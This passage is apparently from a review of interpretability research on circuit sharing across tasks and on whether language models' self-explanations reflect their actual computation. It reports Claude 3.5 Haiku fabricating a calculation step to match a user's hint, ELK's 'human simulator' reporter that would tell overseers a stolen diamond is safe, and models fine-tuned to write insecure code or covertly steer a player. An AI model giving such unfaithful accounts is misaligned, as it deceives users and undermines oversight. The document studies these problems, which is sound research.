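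### Testing the claim of separation

Xu compared the tasks' gradients, which are the directions in which each task would change the weights. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In networks trained on addition and multiplication with the strongest weight decay, gradients from two batches of the same task had a cosine of 0.77 to 0.84. Gradients from different tasks had a cosine of 0.24 to 0.38, so a step that helped one task tended to help the other a little. With half as much decay, the cosine between tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. With the weakest decay, even gradients from the same task had low similarity, so low similarity between tasks means little.

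The output heads look like better evidence for separation. In the three-task networks, the cosine between any two heads stayed between −0.01 and 0.008, and Xu concludes that the tasks occupy separate directions. But long vectors that have nothing to do with each other are almost always nearly perpendicular. For random vectors with $n$ entries, the typical size of the cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{128\times97}}\approx0.009.$$

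The measured cosines between heads are what chance would give. Two heads could use exactly the same information and still have a cosine near zero. For example, shuffling which of the 97 answers each row of a head's weights stands for would produce a new head that uses the same directions in the shared network, but its cosine with the original would usually be close to zero. The measured cosines therefore show that no head is a near-copy of another, but they give very little information about the layers before the heads.

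The paper also describes the network as accommodating its tasks "via geometric separation rather than superposition" and, elsewhere, as implementing them through "overlapping parameter directions rather than disjoint modules". These descriptions are hard to reconcile. The evidence for overlap is that three to eight main directions of change during training are enough to rebuild a network that performs all three tasks. That isn't decisive either, because two unconnected networks trained side by side also change at the same time. A single direction in their combined weights can therefore describe progress on both tasks, and deleting it would damage both.

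Ablation shows more clearly how far the tasks share circuits. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), Xu trained the same three tasks at three model sizes and removed from the final weights the ten directions that mattered most to one task's gradient. Removing addition's directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and on the other tasks by less than one. Xu measures selectivity as the intended damage minus the average collateral damage, divided by their sum, and it exceeded 0.96 in every condition. That figure seems to include the output heads, which are separate by design. Inside the shared layers, the tasks were largely but not completely separate, with selectivity of 0.65 to 0.88, meaning that collateral damage was 6% to 21% of the intended damage.

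Networks may learn separate circuits for addition and multiplication because the two operations have different mathematical structures. Networks often add modulo 97 by representing numbers as angles on a circle, with a particular frequency. Multiplication has the same circular structure only after the numbers are reordered. A network could reuse both circuits to compute the sum of squares, since $x^2+y^2=(x+y)^2-2xy$. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for this reuse by nudging the weights along the main directions of training and recording which inputs were most affected. For the sum of squares, the strength of addition's characteristic frequency was 0.09 when the task was trained alone and 0.20 when it was trained with addition and multiplication.

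Xu takes this as evidence of reuse, but the measurement covers shared layers that are also trained on addition, so the frequency could be there for addition alone. In the runs in the table, the network also generalised on the sum of squares before it did on addition. If it reused anything from addition for the sum of squares, that part must have formed before it could reliably add unseen numbers.

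### Sharing that changes with depth

How much the tasks share at each layer depends partly on whether they have the same inputs and outputs. In Shi and colleagues' networks, the rules had common inputs and separate outputs, and they shared less in the layers closer to the outputs. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add or multiply modulo 100, with the same output units for both operations and an extra input to select the operation. For each operation, they then searched for the smallest set of weights that could still perform it. The two sets overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them.

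Csordás and colleagues also had networks add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Few weights served both pairs. In a feedforward network, removing every weight needed for the first pair reduced accuracy on it to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. Turner and Barak's memory networks also had separate channels, but still shared attractors between tasks. The results may differ because the tasks differ, or because Csordás and colleagues counted individual weights while Turner and Barak compared patterns of activity.

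A single measure of sharing for a whole network can therefore be badly misleading. In the arithmetic networks with a strong L1 penalty, an average over the layers would describe neither the shared first layer nor the specialised third. Because a language model uses the same input and output channels for every task, its tasks may share the first and last layers even if they use separate circuits in the middle. The bank's loan model could show plenty of overlap between decision and explanation in those layers whether or not the explanation is grounded, so an experimenter testing for grounding would have to intervene at the layers where the model forms its decision.

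## Circuit overlap between tasks in language models

The arithmetic networks learned at most five tasks, and their designers chose every one of them. A language model instead learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, which takes grammar in one place and arithmetic or geography in another. Its loss is an average over all $T$ positions in the text:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

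If we group the positions by the skill $k$ that each requires, this becomes a multitask loss, $L=\sum_k\lambda_kL_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the fraction of positions that require skill $k$. Nobody labels these tasks or sets their weights, and the loss doesn't directly reward or penalise sharing circuits between them.

In the theory of small networks, the race between pathways favours shared circuits while conflict between tasks favours separate ones, and both results rest on assumptions that fit language models poorly. Researchers have therefore tried to measure sharing in language models by extracting a circuit for each of several tasks and counting the parts the circuits have in common. The scores range from almost 0 to 1 and depend on the method at least as much as on the tasks.

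### Extracting and scoring circuits

Activation patching tests one part of a model at a time, which is too slow for a model with a million connections between components. Most recent studies approximate it with a method called attribution patching. For an ordinary prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$, they estimate the effect of patching part $c$ as

$$\hat e_c=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}.$$

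Here $a_c$ is the part's activation and $m$ is a score for the correct answer, such as its log-probability. If the activation falls from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is −0.6. One backward pass gives the gradients for every part, so the method can score them all at once. The researchers then keep the parts with the largest effects, either a fixed percentage or just enough to recover most of the model's performance.

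The usual overlap score for two circuits $A$ and $B$ is intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose one circuit has 40 connections, another has 60, and 20 belong to both. Together they have 80 distinct connections, so the score is 20/80, or 0.25, although half of the smaller circuit is shared. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the score would only be 40/60, or 0.67. Two random circuits that each cover a fraction $f$ of the model have an expected score of about $f/(2-f)$, which is 0.05 when each covers a tenth of the model.

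### Two tasks that use the same attention heads

An influential early result came from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first was the name-completion test that Chen and colleagues later used on GPT-2, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In the second, called Colored Objects, the model reads a list of objects with their colours and reports the colour of one of them. The tasks look unlike each other, but about 78% of the attention heads in their circuits were the same. (If two circuits of equal size have 78% of their heads in common, their intersection over union is 0.64, so percentages of this kind are not interchangeable with Jaccard scores.)

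*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* objects to the whole line of work on reuse on the grounds that shared heads could simply be heads that every task needs. A further experiment by Merullo and colleagues partly answers this objection. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right. In the name task, certain middle-layer heads stop later heads from copying the wrong name, but they did not do the same for colours. When the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the Colored Objects circuit would work like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as predicted from the name circuit. Heads that were merely necessary for every task would not have supported such a specific prediction.

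### Large units and the MLP backbone

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* looked for overlap between the circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion weights. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of school science questions. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

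In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only 4% of the model's components, and the other three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the first token in every task. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in addition or the names in the name task. The shared components seem to be general-purpose, though the study didn't examine what the MLP blocks compute.

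Measuring overlap in large units inflates it, and in small models the effect can be extreme. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads. The extraction kept 24 components per circuit, typically about 22 MLP blocks and two heads. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18. The overlap score for two such circuits is therefore at least 18/30, or 0.60, even if they share no heads and the tasks are unrelated. The reported scores for the two Gemma models ran from 0.62 to 1.00. Each block also contains about 9,000 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in a block and still count as sharing it.

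Circuits made of individual MLP neurons gave nearly the opposite result. Their overlap was close to zero for almost every pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions, and ablating a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons. The ablation result is better evidence of separate circuits than the low overlap alone, because it measures an effect on behaviour. But the neurons that recurred in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt, and ablating those neurons for the name task left its accuracy unchanged. These circuits also leave out attention heads, where Merullo and colleagues had found the sharing.

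Addition was the only task with a clearly separate circuit even among the larger units. For each pair of tasks, the study ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit was targeted. For addition, it removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

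### Grammar and other skills

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain processes language in regions separate from those for reasoning and other thought. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar separation in five models with two to eight billion weights. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional tasks, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. If the models had a separate language network, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with each other and little with the circuits for functional tasks.

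The median overlap was low in every category, at 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Overlap among the name task, Colored Objects and box tracking averaged 0.27, which fits the earlier finding in GPT-2 Medium. Recalling a country's capital and recalling a capital's country, which are almost the same task, scored 0.43.

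These scores measure overlap in connections. The circuit for verb agreement covered 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and the one for Colored Objects covered 3.00%. Because the circuits differ in size, the score could not exceed 0.24. Random circuits of these sizes would score about 0.006, so even a score of 0.11 is far above chance.

Every circuit used every MLP block. When Hanna and colleagues left this "MLP backbone" out of the count, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. If the removed connections had been the same in every circuit, any two circuits would have shared at least half their connections, and their overlap would have been at least 0.33. Many of the removed connections must therefore have differed from task to task. They presumably ran between the same MLP blocks, which would mean that the tasks use the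 same blocks but depend on different connections between them.

Hanna and colleagues also tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task. They measured this by faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with all its activations taken from the altered prompt. Median faithfulness was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the two directions between formal and functional tasks. Most circuits therefore performed poorly on tasks other than their own. Still, the formal tasks grouped together on this measure, more clearly when the units were whole components or neurons, even though their circuits shared few parts.

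### Overlap among the strongest heads

MLP blocks can't affect the score if a study counts only attention heads. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) counted only attention heads in a Gemma model with nine billion weights, using three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an equation is correct, and whether a short arithmetic story has the right answer. They searched for a small set of heads, any ten of which could restore at least a quarter of the performance lost when the whole set was removed. They ran the search 20 times for each task and ranked the heads by how often they were selected.

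Grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20% when the count included the less frequently selected heads. Under a stricter threshold they overlapped by 9%, slightly below the 10% for arithmetic and the stories. The heads that the search selected most consistently hardly overlapped between any two tasks. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that each task has its own "super-heads" and shares weaker heads with other tasks.

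This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The comparison has no random baseline, and smaller sets overlap less by chance, so some decline would appear even if strong heads were no more specialised than weak ones. The search also measured performance by training a classifier on the model's final activity, so a head can count as important because it makes the answer easier to read from that activity, even if the model's own answer doesn't depend on it.

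### How noise lowers the score

A low overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits overlap when they should be the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* provides baselines by comparing the top 5% of connections for several variants of each of four tasks, in three models. One variant of the name task, for example, replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The average overlap between variants of the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what the variants changed. Circuits extracted from two halves of the same data had an overlap of 0.58.

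| What the two circuits come from | Units | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection of 5% | Connections | 0.026 | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* |
| Two halves of the same data | Connections | 0.58 | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* |
| Variants of one task | Connections | 0.30–0.66 | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* |
| Ten different tasks | Connections | 0.11 (median) | Hanna and colleagues |
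| Six different tasks, one extraction method | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |
| One task, two extraction methods | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.23 | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |

The last two rows are the most worrying because circuits that one method extracted for different tasks resembled each other more than circuits that different methods extracted for the same task. Both methods may be right, since a language model can have several working circuits for one task.

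A simple calculation shows how quickly noise lowers the score. Suppose two tasks use exactly the same circuit, and each extraction finds a fraction $r$ of it at random and fills the remaining places with unrelated connections that never coincide. The expected overlap is then roughly

$$J=\frac{r^2}{2-r^2}.$$

If errors were independent, an extraction that is 86% correct would give an overlap score of 0.58, and one that is 70% correct would give 0.32. Real errors are not independent, and a method that tends to select the same MLP blocks on every task makes errors that raise the score. The 0.58 baseline is also not a strict ceiling, since one pair of variants reached 0.86.

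Overlap is also a poor guide to whether one circuit can replace another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, but each performed the other's task as well as that task's own circuit did. In another task, Qwen2.5-7B was given a list of eight objects in boxes and had to name the object in a particular box. The circuits for the third and eighth objects had a higher overlap, 0.46, but neither could fully replace the other. On questions about the eighth object, the third-object circuit recovered 39% of the model's performance, while the eighth-object circuit recovered 93%.

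### Interventions that carry over

Running one task's circuit on another task shows what the circuit can do, but not whether the full model uses it that way. Better evidence of functional sharing would be an intervention, chosen using task A alone, that changes the model's behavior on task B as researchers predicted. Random interventions of the same size should not have the same effect on task B, and the chosen intervention should not have it on tasks that are supposed to be separate. The repair of the Colored Objects circuit comes close to this standard because researchers based its design on the name task.

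Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested a similar transfer from symbols to ordinary language in Pythia-410M. Their symbolic prompts contained 200 letters, either mostly B or mostly C, and asked for one of two words, with no correct answer. Changing the counts changed which word the model preferred, and the researchers searched for the attention heads that carried this effect. They also gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbolic yes/no prompts lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

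The heads clearly matter to both tasks, but their role is less certain. Both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the heads might help produce that answer instead of weighing the evidence. A fall in accuracy is also weaker evidence than a predicted change of answer would be. If Li and colleagues could make the model answer as though more reports supported one state, they would have better grounds to conclude that the heads carry the balance of evidence in both tasks.

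Some of the clearest evidence of this kind comes from concepts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, uses in several languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The three prompts activated many of the same features for smallness and the idea of an opposite, while other features tracked the language of the answer.

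The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the word for "cold" in each language. Prompts and answers in different languages have few tokens in common, so shared input and output channels can't easily explain why an intervention built in one language produced a specific, predictable change in the others. The features come from a second model that only approximates Haiku, but the researchers tested the interventions on Haiku itself.

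They also measured overlap on translated paragraphs, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Languages shared the most features in the middle layers and the fewest near the input and output, where the words differ. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. The overlap score is informative here because the interventions had already shown that some shared features do the same job in each language.

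In a comparable test of the bank's loan model, an experimenter could use decisions alone to find a change in activity that makes debt count for less but leaves the recorded amount of debt intact, then check whether the explanation also gives debt less importance. The model should still be able to state the applicant's debt after the change, because decisions and stock explanations can share the representation of that debt. An overlap score between the decision and explanation circuits would also count that shared representation.

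## A language model that adds one way and explains another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. When asked how it had added them, Haiku described the method taught in schools, but the circuit works differently. Haiku's explanation of a sum therefore does not seem to describe the circuit that computes the sum. Haiku does share circuits between some tasks, since the same study found it using many of the same features in several languages.

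### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues started from Haiku's answer and worked backwards through their approximate copy of the model to find which of its 30 million features had contributed to that answer. To learn what a feature does in a sum, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond to numbers in a rough range, and others respond only to particular last digits.

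For 36 + 59, two paths run in parallel:

| Path | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels are approximate, so numbers near 36 and 60 can lead to a sum near 92. The last-digit path raises the probability of 85, 95, 105 and so on, and the rough-size path raises the probability of 95 most among these. An estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one, so a model that adds this way can get the tens digit right without carrying a 1.

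The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year of publication, 1995. That year is 1959 + 36, so the last digits are again 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998. They made this change in Haiku itself, so the result is good evidence that the feature does the adding.

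### What Haiku wrote about its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum in one word, then asked how it got the answer. Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as when they had given Haiku the sum on its own.

Part of the explanation fits the circuit, because one path combines 6 and 9. But the circuit has no carrying step, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate. A carry could exist in a part of the computation that the method misses. Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even those pictures cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Someone could train a classifier to detect a carry in Haiku's activity, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation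 in Language Models* (2026) does for models that write out their sums. But detecting one would not show that Haiku uses it.

Research on other models makes the traced circuit more plausible. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reviews evidence that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and often represent numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. In its own experiments with a small Llama model, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those it was trained on. A model that carried digits column by column should cope better with longer numbers, although trouble representing those numbers may also have contributed to the collapse.

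A bigger gap is that Lindsey and colleagues did not trace the circuit that produced the explanation. They showed only that the explanation doesn't match how Haiku added. That circuit may overlap with the addition circuit, because Haiku probably uses the same feature for 6 + 9 in the original sum and when it writes "15" after "6+9=" in the explanation. The explanation would still misdescribe the original sum, because Haiku would be using the feature to do schoolbook addition, not to report how it had added before.

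In another case, the researchers did trace how Haiku produced a misleading explanation. Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily do, and then multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but it had got that number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the user's number, Haiku's written steps led to the new number. When they gave similar hints on a problem that required the square root of 64, Haiku still computed 8, so the same model can write steps that match its computation on one problem and make them up on another.

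### Why training teaches both

In pretraining, a model's loss on the text "36+59=95" is higher if it gives 95 a low probability. The text doesn't show a method, so any circuit that gets the sum right lowers the loss. Other texts explain sums, and people who learned to carry wrote most of them. The model lowers its loss on those texts by predicting what such a person would write. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Haiku's explanation differs from its method because it learned to explain arithmetic by simulating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it.

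The multitask loss therefore has separate terms for sums and explanations. One depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct sum, and the other on the probability it assigns to the human explanation. Replacing Haiku's two paths with a carrying circuit that gave the same answers would change neither term, as long as the rest of the model stayed the same.

The training loss can penalize a true explanation of how the model adds. Suppose the training text describes carrying. A model that gives this description a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on it. If the model instead usually describes the rough estimate it makes, and gives the carrying description a probability of 0.1, its loss is 2.3. Later training on human ratings would probably not correct this, since raters can check that the schoolbook steps are valid but cannot see the circuit.

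### The same loss from a second mechanism

Researchers can also train a model on true descriptions of its own computations, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does. One might expect such a model to have to read its internal state in order to describe it. It doesn't have to, for the following reasons:

1. The loss depends only on the words of the report.
2. With the weights fixed, the prompt determines the internal state. If the state is $h=f(x)$ for a prompt $x$, and $r(h)$ is the correct report, then $r(f(x))$ is a function of the prompt alone.
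3. A second mechanism can compute this function, or approximate it well enough on the training prompts, without using $h$.
4. The second mechanism therefore earns the same loss as one that reads $h$.

Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. If the state is complicated, the second mechanism may have to repeat most of the computation that produced it, and reading the state would take less. But many reports need very little of that detail. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a linear classifier could match the models' performance on several tests of introspection. The classifier used only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's words before any layer has processed them. A model could therefore have done as well on those tests without using any later internal state.

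Premise 2 holds only while the weights stay fixed. If further training changes the state that a prompt produces, the correct report changes too, and a mechanism that learned the old function will give outdated reports.

The argument shows only that accuracy on ordinary prompts can't prove that a model's reports are grounded. Errors can't prove that they are ungrounded either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) considers a model whose answer depends on a feature of the prompt that its explanation never mentions. The computation that writes the explanation may not use that feature, or may use it without naming it, and the transcript would look the same. Likewise, Haiku's explanation of how it adds may draw on the addition circuit in some way even though it is false.

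A model's state can also affect its report through text the model has written. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) holds that introspection requires a causal connection between a state and the report of it. In one of its examples, a model estimates its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, by examining a passage it has just written. The estimate depends on the temperature, but another model could reach the same estimate by reading the same passage.

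### A formal version and a test on three models

Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, states the argument for models under steering, in which an experimenter adds a vector to a model's activity to push it towards, say, joy. Let $I$ be the steering that the question names, $H_I$ the internal state it produces, $C$ the rest of the prompt, and $D$ any examples in the prompt. The report $R$ can then come from either of two mechanisms:

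$$R=g(H_I,C,D,\varepsilon)\quad\text{or}\quad R=\phi(C,D,\text{name of }I,\eta)$$

The first is grounded because the report varies with the internal state while the prompt stays the same. The second is prompt-bound because the report depends only on the prompt and the name of the steering. $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are random noise.

With the steering fixed, any grounded mechanism gives each possible report some probability for each prompt, and a prompt-bound mechanism can copy those probabilities. If the grounded mechanism outputs "calm" 70% of the time and "joyful" 30% of the time, the copy draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "calm" whenever the number is below 0.7. We can't distinguish the two from any number of prompts and reports. To do that, someone has to change the internal state while keeping the prompt the same. This proves that such a copy exists as a mathematical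 function, but not that training would produce it.

Konrad steered Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B toward joy, anger, fear or calm. In each of 240 cases, a steered model answered a question about how it felt, and the same model without steering then had to predict that answer. In some conditions, its prompt included four example answers from the wrong steering, such as anger when the question was about joy.

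The score, called source pull, is the report's word overlap with the answer under the wrong steering minus its overlap with the answer under the named steering. A positive score means the report is closer to the answer under the wrong steering.

| Condition | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Wrong examples, no label | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.114 |
| Wrong examples, correct label | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.010 |
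| Wrong examples, false label | −0.010 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| The steered answer itself | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

Unlabelled wrong examples pulled all three models towards the wrong answers. With a correct label, the pull was close to zero. A false label restored it in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen. The two labelled conditions used a different answer format from the unlabelled one, so they are best compared with each other.

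These effects are small. A perfect report would get the same score as the steered answer, between −0.75 and −0.96, but four wrong examples produced a pull of only 0.03 to 0.11. Llama's shift from no examples to wrong ones was the largest, at about 14% of that range. With eight examples, the pull rose to 0.11 in Qwen and Gemma and 0.18 in Llama.

The scores without examples may be more informative. They are so close to zero that the reports were hardly more like the right answer than the wrong one, even with nothing misleading in the prompt. This is not surprising, because the steering took place in a separate run. The model writing the report was never in the state it had to describe, so it could only predict the steering's effects. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* acknowledges this and defines its two mechanisms by what the reports vary with. Following the unlabelled examples was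 also fairly reasonable, since the prompt presented them as earlier answers and didn't mention that they came from a different steering. The experiment shows that misleading examples can sway a model's predictions about itself, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can report a state it is in. Testing that would require changing the state while keeping the prompt the same.

### Direct translators and human simulators

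*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed much the same problem earlier for reports about the outside world. It describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The predicted video would look fine, although the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to get the video right.

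The owners therefore add a reporter, a second output stage that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on scenes that people understand well enough to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
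- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

On every training scene, what people believe is true, so the two reporters have identical losses. If a thief tampers with the camera in a way no person could notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't.

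Haiku explains its addition the way one would expect a human simulator to. A person who saw only the addition problem and its answer would probably assume that someone had carried the 1. The parallel is not exact, since the vault's reporter describes a diamond and Haiku describes its own processing. The human simulator does use some of the predictor's internal activity, because it needs the predicted video, but it doesn't use the part that represents where the diamond is. In this respect it is like a loan explanation that shares only the representation of debt with the decision.

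### Which mechanism training may favour

When two mechanisms have the same loss, which one the network learns depends on other features of training. Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that would favour the direct translator, and reject a penalty once they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show how a penalty could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

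A penalty on complexity seems to favor the direct translator while the predictor is small, but it favors the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, which is large but fixed in size. The translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor, and this gets harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the vault as a mass of atoms, even finding the people in the room could take a long series of steps.

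Speed favours translation for a similar reason, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. Simulating a person requires reasoning through the human model to answer even one question. Here too, translation could be slow if the predictor is very large, while a simulated person might find the training questions easy. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than their others, and think that a well-chosen set of hard questions might still make translation faster than simulation.

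They also consider penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to work out that the diamond is gone before it can work out what the video will show, so a translator could stop earlier than a simulator. But if a skilled thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is gone.

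The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals, one of which was to train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. Translation might be the simplest option for the first predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The proposal relies on the starting point to decide between equally good solutions, as happened in Turner and Barak's memory networks. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, quite different way of making predictions. Simulating a person could be simpler than adding a new translation for it, so the resulting reporter might mix translation and simulation.

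For language models, the reuse of existing circuits may matter more than simplicity or speed. An existing path has a head start over a new one, as in the theory of gated linear networks. Pretraining on human writing trains a model to predict what people would say. It also trains some translation, because the model has to put what it has learned about the world into words. But predicting ordinary text almost never requires the model to describe its own way of adding. Human simulation is therefore probably a stronger default for reports about a model's own processing than for reports about the world.

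### Changing the state or the behaviour

An experimenter could test Haiku's explanation directly by replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 while Haiku computes 36 + 59. This would probably change the answer from 95 to 98. Even an explanation based only on the conversation's text could then change, because the text would include the 98. The experimenter should therefore write 95 into the conversation and keep the altered activity from the sum, so that this activity is the only difference from an unaltered run when Haiku explains itself. As in the test of the loan model, Haiku should still be able to state the original numbers.

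The explanation also has to change to match what the intervention changed. One contest proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center replied that a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its reports would depend causally on the internal state without describing it.

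A model that passes such a test for one kind of report may not pass it for another. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) altered activity inside Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Two of the introspective abilities it tested were most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the model. Another was most sensitive to changes at an earlier layer, so it probably relies on a different mechanism.

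The other approach is to change the model's behaviour without training it on new explanations, and see whether its explanations change to match. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that trained explanations did. This test suits the bank's loan model, because if its decisions come to depend on postcodes, some applicants will get a different result. The test can't check Haiku's explanation of how it adds, because carrying and estimating give the same sums.

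## Reports and behaviour that change together without joint training

If a model's behaviour and its self-reports depend on the same mechanisms, changing one should change the other, even without training the other directly. Researchers have found this after training a model to have a habit, after altering its internal activity, and after training it on statements of principle. These results are evidence that behaviour and self-reports share some of the same computation, though perhaps only a part that comes before the decision.

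### Habits that models can describe

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a habit, with no descriptions of it. The models could then describe the habit when asked. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, took up three of these designs:

- *Risky choices*: Gemma-2-9B learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. The researchers then asked whether it preferred risk or safety.
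- *Insecure code*: Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B learned to write software with security flaws. The researchers asked how secure its code was.
- *Make Me Say*: Gemma-2-27B learned to get another player to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first or letting the player guess the aim. The researchers asked which word it wanted the user to say.

Bozoukov and colleagues also limited what training could change. They froze the model's weights $W$ and added an adapter, a small trainable correction, to a single weight matrix. In its smallest form, called rank 1, the layer computes

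$$h=Wx+\alpha\,b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $a$ and $b$ are trained vectors, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The number $a^{\top}x$ can vary from token to token, but the correction always points along $b$. Everything that training did to the model's choices and to its self-descriptions therefore had to pass through one direction in one layer.

The table gives the share of answers that a grader classified as self-aware.

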